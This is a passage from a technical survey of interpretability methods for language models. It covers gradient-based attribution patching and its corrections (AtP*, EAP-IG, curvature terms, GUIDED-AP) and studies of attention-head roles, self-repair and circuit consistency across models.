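The gradient $\partial D / \partial c$ measures how fast $D$ changes with each entry of $c$, through all paths in the later layers. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes this gradient for all components at once. The estimate needs one forward pass on each prompt, to get $c(x)$ and $c(\tilde{x})$, and one backward pass on the clean prompt. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, though it needs considerably more memory. For Chinchilla's neurons, the estimate therefore takes roughly 700 million times less computation than a full sweep of exact patching.

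The formula resembles the one for the direct effect, but uses the gradient instead of the unembedding matrix. For a last-layer component followed only by the unembedding, the two are equal when $r$ is fixed.

We can test the gradient estimate on the made-up model with heads A and B and MLP M. M removes half of the value in each of the first two entries, so the gradient of $D$ with respect to A's output is (0.5, −0.5, 0). A's corrupted output differs from its clean one by (−4, 4, 0), and the dot product is −4, which equals the total effect. The estimate for M is also exact, at +4. For head B, the estimate is 0, although the true effect is −4. A attends entirely to one name or the other, so a tiny change in B's flag has no effect and the gradient is zero.

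### What happens when attention is saturated

Real attention is smoother than this but can come close. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of its score $s$, measured relative to the other tokens' combined score:

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose patching lowers the score from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, about 1/45 of the actual drop.

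The gradient works well in the opposite direction. Starting from −2, where the slope is 0.105, it predicts a rise of 0.84, compared with a true rise of 0.88. But denoising, which takes gradients on the corrupted run, is not always more reliable. Kramár and colleagues found that their improved method did notably worse with denoising on the indirect-object task, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

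They tested attribution patching on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many important queries and keys ranked far lower by estimated effect than by exact effect. Patching these often changed an attention weight a lot, as expected if saturation was the cause.

The linear estimate also gets worse for larger components, because a bigger change is more likely to leave the region where the function is roughly straight. *RelP* (2025) compared estimates with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching estimates had almost no correlation (0.006) with the exact effects. The study's own method, relevance patching, reached 0.956 for the same components. It still multiplies by the activation difference but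 replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total score from each layer to the next (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). It also takes a single backward pass. Relevance patching had the greatest advantage for MLP outputs and the residual stream, which are coarser units than single neurons.

### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues call their improved version AtP\*. It changes attribution patching in two places.

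The change for saturation is to stop using a gradient for the softmax. For a query, the method combines the corrupted query with the clean keys and computes the resulting attention weights $A'_j$ exactly. It uses gradients only from there onwards:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}(q) = \sum_j \big(A'_j - A_j\big)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial A_j}$$

In the example above, this uses the true drop of 0.88 instead of 0.02. Keys are harder to correct, since each key affects the attention of every later position. Doing the calculation separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one score rescales the weights on all the other tokens by a common factor, so the calculation can be done in time proportional to the square of the length. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

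The other change deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. A component with a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9 has a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is.

To catch such cases, the researchers recompute the gradients once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer's output. They call this GradDrop and combine the results as

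$$\hat{s}(c) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big|\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}_{-\ell}(c)\Big|$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}_{-\ell}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer gives zero. Suppose that the model in the example has 36 layers and that a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking any of the 34 unrelated ones still gives 0.1, and the average is 0.38. This is still too low, but nearly four times the old score, and may be enough to get the component onto a shortlist.

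The evidence that cancellation caused the misses is mixed. GradDrop greatly improved the scores of three badly underestimated neurons in Pythia 12B. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop also takes a relatively large amount of compute, with one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results.

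#### Checking candidates and bounding what is missing

The researchers use these estimates only to choose which components to patch. They go down the ranking and measure each component's effect exactly, which reveals any estimate that was too high. The serious mistakes are therefore low estimates for important components, because nobody will check them.

They judged each method by the number of forward passes, including those for checking, that it took to find the components with the largest true effects. They compared attribution patching with several ways of patching components in groups, such as patching fixed blocks and testing the components inside a block only if the whole block had a large effect. The prompts included a matched pair about cities (Barcelona and Beijing), a pair of indirect-object sentences and two unrelated snippets of text. Two larger sets contained 120 pairs of indirect-object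 sentences and 100 pairs that called for "a" or "an".

Attribution patching beat all the grouping methods, and AtP\* was better still. It was only slightly less effective on the unrelated snippets, so it does not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. For sets of prompts, the researchers therefore recommend the softmax correction for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. They take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, since a component may help on some prompts and hurt on others.

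Patching random subsets of the components left off the shortlist can show whether an important one is missing. If effects roughly add up, a component's own effect can be estimated as the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the shortlist could have missed.

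Backup heads could violate the assumption that effects add up, but each subset contains only about 1% or 3% of the components. Under a simple model of pairwise interactions, the resulting bias is proportional to that fraction. The limit applies to average effects, so a component that matters for only one name in the dataset can still go undetected.

Kramár and colleagues measured success by how accurately their methods ranked causal effects. They present no evidence on how close the estimated effect sizes are to the true ones, and they did not compare their shortlists with circuits that people had found by hand. They used Chinchilla to illustrate how much compute exact patching requires, but did not test AtP\* on it.

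### From components to connections

A list of important components doesn't show which ones feed which, so researchers score edges. An edge runs from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when each head and each MLP counts as a component and a head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs.

*Query Circuits* (2025) measured how long it takes to find a circuit for one indirect-object sentence in GPT-2 Large. ACDC, an automated search that patches edges individually, took about five hours on an A100 GPU. Edge attribution patching took less than ten seconds.

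Edge attribution patching uses the fact that components add to the residual stream. If the output of $u$ changes by some amount, and everything between $u$ and $v$ stays the same, the input of $v$ changes by that same amount (apart from normalisation). The estimate for the edge is therefore

$$\widehat{E}(u \to v) = \big(u(\tilde{x}) - u(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v}\bigg|_{x}$$

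with $\mathrm{in}_v$ the input of $v$. The left factor depends only on $u$ and the right factor only on $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply all of both, and each edge then takes a single dot product.

The number of dot products still grows with the square of the number of components. According to Kramár and colleagues, the dot products already take more compute than the passes themselves in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Scoring the edges between individual neurons is harder still. Multiplying the weight matrices together in advance saves work at each token, but in an 80-layer model with four neurons for every entry of the residual stream, the products take up 79 times as much space as the MLP weights.

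*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) first used these scores to find circuits, and the results overlapped closely with circuits worked out by hand. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, objected that a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still not reproduce the model's behaviour. They traced part of this problem to flat gradients, which also cause the failure with saturated attention.

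#### Integrated gradients

Their remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. One can't blend two sentences, but one can blend their token embeddings. Writing $e(x)$ for the embeddings of prompt $x$, the method, called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), computes

$$\widehat{E}_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = \big(u(\tilde{x}) - u(x)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial D}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v}\bigg|_{e(\tilde{x}) + \frac{k}{m}\left(e(x) - e(\tilde{x})\right)}$$

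They use $m = 5$. In the sigmoid example, if the score moved evenly from −2 to 6, the five gradients would be those at −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6. Their average is 0.097, so the predicted drop is 0.78. This is much closer to the actual drop of 0.88 than the 0.02 predicted from the gradient at 6 alone. In a real model the score may not move evenly, so the improvement varies.

Hanna and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with six simple tasks. For each task they built circuits of increasing size from the edge scores, replaced every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value, and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

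| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Both gradient methods level off at a faithfulness of about 0.6; circuits from exact patching exceed 0.8 |
| Gender of pronouns | The two gradient methods do about equally well, slightly below exact patching for small circuits |
| A later year than the one given | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 for small circuits |
| Country of a capital | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 at every size |
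| Subject–verb agreement | Plain edge attribution completely fails below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does not |
| Category of a word | With 2,000 edges, a version of EAP-IG is fully faithful; plain edge attribution is about halfway |

In the agreement task, plain edge attribution underestimated the importance of the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the circuit needs. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, so the researchers had to remove those heads.

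EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching, and its top 50 or so edges agreed better with the exact ranking. Its agreement over the full ranking was worse, and its total error was not consistently smaller. EAP-IG can still work better because the most critical edges matter much more for faithfulness than the thousands of unimportant ones.

In the word-category task, the best version of EAP-IG found circuits that outperformed even those based on exact scores. The researchers warn that this may be because it left out heads that make the right answer less likely. Such a circuit would perform well but would not fully explain what the model does.

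The averaging also permits metrics such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's whole distribution over next tokens is from the original one and doesn't require a right and wrong token. At the clean prompt, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so plain edge attribution would score every edge at zero. Taking gradients at blended prompts avoids this problem. But *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all these variants still need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one.

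### Correcting for curvature

Another way to improve the estimate is to keep the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = c(\tilde{x}) - c(x)$,

$$\mathrm{TE}(c) = \delta \cdot \nabla D + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ with respect to the component's output. It records how the gradient itself changes as the output changes. The full matrix would be very large, but the correction needs only the vector $H\delta$, and differentiating the number $\delta \cdot \nabla D$ a second time yields it directly. This is the approach of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, who tested it on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

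For a saturated component, a single second-order step doesn't help much. In the sigmoid example it predicts a drop of 0.10. Splitting the change into five steps and applying the correction at each of them gives 0.92, slightly above the true 0.88. Zhang and Wang therefore offer both a one-step and a multi-step version. The table shows their average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

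| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia 410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On Pythia 410M, the single step overshot and doubled the error. Neither version helped much on factual prompts, so curvature is probably not the whole problem there. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, averaging a head's gradient along the path from its clean to its corrupted output must give the exact effect with enough steps. But with 35 steps, the error on the Pythia indirect-object task was 18.5%, so something besides curvature seems to separate the estimates from the reference values.

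#### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that the main error comes from nonlinearities in the network downstream of the component rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network differed from the local curvature of a neuron's activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the local curvature as a correction produced errors above 750%.

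This conclusion is hard to avoid for the output of an attention head, because the head's own softmax comes before the point of measurement. It is also compatible with the results on AtP\*, which concern queries and keys, where the softmax comes after that point.

The case is weaker for neurons. The local formula they tested, $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(z)\,\delta^2$, leaves out how strongly the neuron's activation affects the output, so it was unlikely to match. Their own measurements also point the other way. In Pythia 410M, attribution patching had a typical error of 35% when they measured neurons before the activation function and 4% after it. The intervention is the same, and the only difference is whether the estimate passes through the neuron's own activation function. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to measure after the activation function for this reason. Doing so requires no extra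 computation and leaves little for the second-order correction to improve (2–7%).

Zhang and Wang also report lower errors than AtP\* on Pythia 410M, 1.0% against 2.9% for attention heads. They wrote their own version of AtP\* because no official code exists, and they describe both of its changes differently from the original paper, so the comparison may not be fair.

#### A warning score

The size of the second-order term relative to the first gives a warning that an estimate may be unreliable:

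$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\delta \cdot \nabla D|}$$

A score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate's size completely or reverse its sign. On Pythia 410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. Across all thresholds, the area under the ROC curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest changes or smallest effects raised the area above 0.97.

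For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small detects repeated tokens in the indirect-object task and ranks 7th of 144 heads by exact effect. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, too low to be included in most circuits. Its warning score was 1.32, and the one-step correction raised the head to 12th.

The proposed method screens all components with attribution patching, flags the suspicious ones and corrects only those. But the numerator of the score is twice the size of the one-step correction, so computing the score already gives that correction. Flagging saves work only if the next step is a method that needs more compute, such as the five-step correction or exact patching.

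Correcting one head by itself takes two backward passes, which require more computation than the single forward pass that would give the exact answer. The method is therefore worthwhile only if it handles all heads together, as Zhang and Wang describe in an appendix. However, each head's share of this joint calculation also includes its interactions with every other head. A follow-up paper describes this problem and uses random signs to average out the interactions, which adds some noise.

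### Correcting with a few exact measurements

The follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026), shares two authors with the curvature paper, so the two are not independent lines of evidence. Its main method, GUIDED-AP, relies on a pattern in the errors rather than on a model of the curvature. On a given prompt, the estimates for many neurons in a layer are off in the same direction.

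For one layer and one prompt, the procedure is to

1. estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching;
2. sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw a small sample from each;
3. patch the sampled neurons exactly and take the median of their errors;
4. add this median to the estimates of all unmeasured neurons;
5. spend the rest of the budget on patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

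The budget was 256 exact measurements per layer, in layers with 14,336 neurons in the case of Gemma 2 9B. The baseline spent the same running time on checking the largest estimates and corrected nothing. The table gives the reduction in average error relative to this baseline:

| Model | Indirect objects | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
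| Qwen3 32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the average error went up in eight of nine cases and nearly doubled on two of the Gemma tasks.

GUIDED-AP mainly improves the estimates for the thousands of neurons with small effects, which matters for adding up or comparing effects across a layer. It helps little with finding the most important neurons, because both methods identified the ten largest effects almost perfectly. It also doesn't always save time. In reducing the error on Gemma to 1% of the summed effects, it was 7.9 times faster than checking alone on indirect objects but slower on subject–verb agreement, and on facts it didn't reach 1%.

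The researchers also tried to learn each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct the head's average effect on new ones. This cut the error of the averages by 75–79% on factual prompts in Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They project that, where the correction helps, it saves as much computation as the initial measurements took after 500 to 2,700 prompts. However, the error rose by 52% on indirect-object prompts in Qwen2.5, likely because they had measured mainly heads with large estimates, whose errors on those prompts were not typical.

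Qwen3 32B is the largest model in any of these comparisons with exact patching, and researchers tested neurons in only three of its layers, on between 10 and 40 groups of prompts per task. AtP\* has been tested only on models with up to 12 billion parameters, the curvature correction up to 9 billion and relevance patching up to 7 billion. The accuracy of gradient estimates in models with 70 or 405 billion parameters is therefore unknown. Measuring it for attention heads would take little compute, since an exact sweep of the heads in a model like Chinchilla takes about half an hour of GPU time per pair of prompts.

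## Attention heads in larger models

Ranking heads by their causal effect, exact or estimated, shows which ones matter for a behaviour but not what they do. Researchers describe what a head does by giving it a role, such as name mover in GPT-2 small or correct-letter head in Chinchilla. A role needs separate evidence for where the head attends, what it copies from there and whether the model depends on the result.

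The attention pattern shows where a head attends, and one forward pass produces it for every head. To find out what a head writes, researchers can use direct logit attribution or trace its output to later components. They need to intervene to find out whether the model depends on the head. They ablate it by replacing its output with zeros, its average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt, then measure how the model's answer changes.

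Attention patterns, effects on logits, and ablation results can disagree about what a head does. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and a few "negative" heads all attend to the right name, but the negative heads lower its logit, as *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would group them together. Ablation can also mislead, because removing a head that contributes to the right answer may barely change the model's output.

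### When the rest of the model compensates

Disabling GPT-2 small's name movers hardly hurt its performance on the sentences about Mary and John, because backup heads took over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for similar compensation in ordinary text. They compare the change in the right token's logit after an ablation with the change in the ablated head's own direct effect:

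$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output with its output from unrelated text, so its new direct effect is usually close to zero. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters, many heads in the later layers showed partial self-repair. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head made the right token more likely.

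Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream shorter, so the normalisation factor $r$ falls to a smaller value $r'$. For a head with no later components, this gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{r}{r'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{r}{r'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If the correct token's logit is 15 and $r/r'$ is 1.02, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, even though no other component has responded to the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Setting a head's output to zero changes the length of the residual stream more than other ablations do, so they suggest either holding $r$ fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

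Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution, as MLP M does in the made-up model. Removing the head also removes some of this cancellation. Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons in its last MLP, but on more than 40% of the tokens where a particular head's direct effect was largest, a single one of them made up for a tenth of that effect.

*Copy Suppression* describes two ways that attention heads compensate when the name movers no longer promote the right name. Negative heads attend to the name less and so suppress it less, while backup heads attend to it more and copy it. Rushing and Nanda doubt that backup heads are merely spares. The same heads copy names in other texts, and they begin to do so on these sentences if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Perhaps several heads can copy the name, and the later ones stay inactive if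 an earlier one has already copied it. However, previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, and induction heads don't seem to have such substitutes.

Partial repair rarely hides an important head completely, since a few heads usually have much larger effects than the rest. A dormant backup head is harder to find, because ablating it alone changes almost nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the known main heads and compares the remaining heads before and after doing so. It identified the eight known backup name movers in GPT-2 small with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ablating single heads and 0.67 for AtP\* with GradDrop. But the experimenter must already know the main heads, so the method can't be the first step in an unexplored model.

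### Too many heads, and not quite separate ones

Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 attention heads, too many to inspect by hand, and many attention patterns are uninformative anyway. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) classed between 43% and 78% of the heads in five small models as attending mainly to the first token. Models commonly attend heavily to this token regardless of what it is.

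Many recent models also share keys and values between heads. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, has 16 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values. Each head still has its own query and output, so an experimenter can ablate it separately. But patching a key or value changes two heads at once in Qwen3 1.7B, and 16 in Llama 3.1 405B.

Heads may also be the wrong units of analysis. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis of attention superposition, which holds that several heads may carry out one elementary operation together and that one head may take part in several operations. Successor heads, for instance, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", but they also help with acronyms and copying. If several heads share an operation, ablating one may have little effect, and no single attention pattern describes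 what they do together.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Work on small models could still guide the study of larger ones if the same roles exist in both, even when different heads fill them. The earlier evidence for this comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, whose developers published 154 snapshots of each model from its training on 300 billion tokens. For each of four simple tasks, they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

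The heads in these circuits changed during training. In Pythia 160M, L4 H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, L5 H9, lost that behaviour near the end of training, while L11 H0 became more of a successor head. The model's performance stayed roughly constant through these changes.

To test whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained Pythia 160M completes the indirect-object sentences. It follows much the same three steps as GPT-2 small. It detects the repeated name, then uses S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the sentence's subject, which is the repeated name), and then uses the name movers. Copy suppression heads also lower the logit of the repeated name. For each step, they patched only the relevant paths and divided the effect by that of patching all the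 heads that could have contributed. The heads that write the answer scored above 70%, and the other steps mostly scored above 50%. These results held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at all the snapshots they tested after the circuit had formed.

The larger models' circuits contain duplicate-token heads, which detect that a word has occurred before, but the circuit in Pythia 160M does not. Copy suppression heads help Pythia by making the wrong name less likely, whereas in GPT-2 small they make the right name less likely. The number of components in a circuit also rises with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9.

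These models share an architecture and training data, and the three-step test checks only for an algorithm already found in Pythia 160M. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider variety of algorithms.

### Selecting heads by their attention pattern

In June 2026, Xu tested whether the familiar roles carry over to models with different training. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. There were four tasks:

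- completing indirect-object sentences (500 prompts);
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year (500 prompts);
- continuing a sequence of days, months, ordinals or numbers (118 prompts);
- recalling which of two people lives in which city, a simple case of variable binding (500 prompts).

For each task, Xu selected the five heads whose attention best matched an expected pattern, such as attending from the last token to the right name. Xu then ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu ablated ten random groups of five heads from the same layers. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation for the random groups in brackets.

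| Selected heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, name-mover pattern | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Indirect objects, S-inhibition pattern | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Later year | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| Next in sequence | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |

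Xu also ablated induction heads and previous-token heads, chosen by general criteria rather than for a particular task. On the indirect-object task, removing the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points but raised the accuracy of both other models. In OLMoE, these heads mattered most on the other three tasks, though only by about a point on the later-years task. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may generally build on previous-token heads, but has tested only OLMoE.

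Selecting heads by their attention pattern failed most clearly on variable binding. When Xu ablated the five selected heads in Pythia, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the city. Excluding such heads and selecting again gave a group whose ablation lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same fix didn't work in OLMo, where several first-token heads contribute to the task. Xu therefore recommends also ablating the selected heads individually.

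The random controls cast doubt on some of the apparent successes. In OLMo, all five heads selected for sequences are in the first layer, where removing any five heads does great damage. Pythia's loss of 38 points on the same task is well within the spread of losses from removing random groups of heads. Xu reports no figures from ten random groups for the previous-token heads, although removing those heads had several of the largest effects. GPT-2 small also had an unexplained low baseline in Xu's test, where it preferred the right name in only 57% of the indirect-object sentences, compared with 99.3% in the original study by Wang and colleagues.

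Ablating heads can also affect a model without changing its accuracy much. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE hardly changed its accuracy on indirect objects, but reduced the average logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95.

A group of heads may contribute to a behaviour even if removing it does no harm. Xu calls Pythia's name-mover-pattern heads a correlate of the behaviour rather than a cause, because removing them did no harm. But removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered performance by 53 points, compared with 33 for removing the S-inhibition heads alone. Compensation between the two groups would produce this result.

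It might also explain much of the apparent conflict with Tigges and colleagues, whose range of model sizes includes Pythia 1B. They measured influence along particular paths and required each head to pass both a behavioural and a causal test, whereas Xu selected heads by attention alone and measured the total effect of removing them. Models in one family may well share an algorithm even if attention patterns don't reliably show which heads carry it out.

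### A circuit for plural pronouns

Researchers still assign roles to heads by combining patching with attention patterns. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio did this in *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (September 2026), mainly studying Qwen3 1.7B, and found similar attention patterns in Qwen3 0.6B and GPT-2 medium. The natural continuation of "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" is "them", but it becomes "her" when "bike" replaces "sister". They wrote 300 prompts of each kind, kept the plural prompts on which the model predicted a plural pronoun, and patched activations from the "bike" versions into those prompts.

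Only the attention block in layer 23 directly affected the output, and its heads L23 H12 and L23 H13 had the strongest influence. Dang and colleagues call them pronoun selection heads. In the plural prompts they attended to both "Mary" and "sister", and in the singular ones mainly to "Mary". The more they attended to the second person mentioned relative to the first, the more the model favoured the plural pronoun (a correlation of about 0.78).

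Patching these heads' queries at the last token had no effect, but patching their keys and values at "sister" did. The researchers then looked for what shapes the values. Heads in Qwen3 share keys and values, so they first found shared sets in layers 15 to 21 and then had to examine the attention patterns of the heads that use each set. L17 H9, which had the strongest influence, attends from the last token to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", so they named it a plurality formation head. An earlier head, L13 H6, attends from pronouns to the people they refer to.

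The attention pattern of L17 H9 can't explain the head's effect in the patching experiments. In those experiments, the head influenced the value at "sister", but the attention pattern describes what the head copies to the last token, and information can't flow from there back to "sister". The head may be active at both positions. Dang and colleagues present its role as a hypothesis. They did not aim to extract a complete circuit, and they left the MLPs mostly unexplored.

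### Replacing heads with smaller units

If several heads share an operation, it may help to divide attention differently. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), the method that He and colleagues propose, replaces the heads of a layer with thousands of much simpler ones. The researchers train this substitute to reproduce the attention block's output from the same input. Each Lorsa head reads a single direction $w_v$ of the residual stream and writes a single direction $w_o$:

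$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(x_j \cdot w_v^h), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

The number $z_i^h$ measures how active head $h$ is at position $i$, and only the $K$ most active heads at each position contribute to the output. The separate terms of $z_i^h$ show which earlier tokens the activity came from.

In Pythia 160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 attention heads in each layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 attention heads in each layer, with 128 active at a time. The Lorsa heads for one Llama layer have 512 million parameters in total, so those for all 32 layers have about twice as many parameters as the model itself.

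Some Lorsa heads are narrow versions of known types. One in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you", a function that two of the original heads share almost equally. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

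He and colleagues also used Lorsa to estimate how common attention superposition is. Their appendix reports that in Pythia 160M, about half of the Lorsa heads came mostly from one original head, a quarter from two and the rest from three or more. The main text gives a conflicting figure of about 25% for the share spread over several heads. These figures are evidence of superposition in the model only if the Lorsa heads correspond to real units of its computation.

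The queries and keys are still hard to interpret. Lorsa performed much worse with smaller ones, so the researchers kept them at full size and shared them among groups of 64 or 128 heads. Lorsa therefore simplifies what a head copies much more than why it attends. It also left about 11% of the variance in the attention output unexplained in one set of tests, and most of its heads were inactive. Since it treats each layer separately, it can't represent an operation spread over several layers. The conference version, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds induction heads that work on characters rather than whole tokens.

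### Tracing why a head attends

ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, analyses the queries and keys of the original heads. (ACC stands for attention-causal communication.) It applies singular value decomposition to the product of a head's query and key matrices, which splits the attention score into a sum over paired directions $u_k$ and $v_k$:

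$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k)$$

Since $x_i$ is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the score divides further, into one term for each combination of a component and a direction. Each combination is a candidate signal, something an earlier component may have written that makes the head attend. For a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++

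1. lists the candidate signals at both tokens;
2. ranks them by their contribution to the attention weight after the softmax, using integrated gradients;
3. removes them from the top of the ranking until the weight falls below a threshold;
4. keeps the removed signals as the cause of the attention, and repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that produced them.

The trace starts from the components with a direct effect on the answer. It requires only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. For indirect-object sentences in Gemma 2 2B, the graphs averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the earlier version of the method.

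Franco and colleagues found that an attention head can perform the same role through different mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, the name mover head L9 H9 copies the right name whether it comes first or second in the sentence. When the name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", which causes L9 H9 to attend to it. When the name comes first, L9 H9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The multilingual model mGPT often used the same components but different signals for prompts in different languages.

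A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and a judge model checked whether they fitted various passages. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for passages that strongly activate the signal than for random ones. By this rather lenient standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The low figure for Gemma is discouraging for work on larger models, but three models are too few to show that size is the cause, and GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M differ by 13 points despite being similar in size.

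ACC++ does not trace why an MLP produced a signal, and its threshold depends on a rule of thumb. Its removal test shows what made a head attend, but not what determined the model's answer.

### Training a model to attend to less

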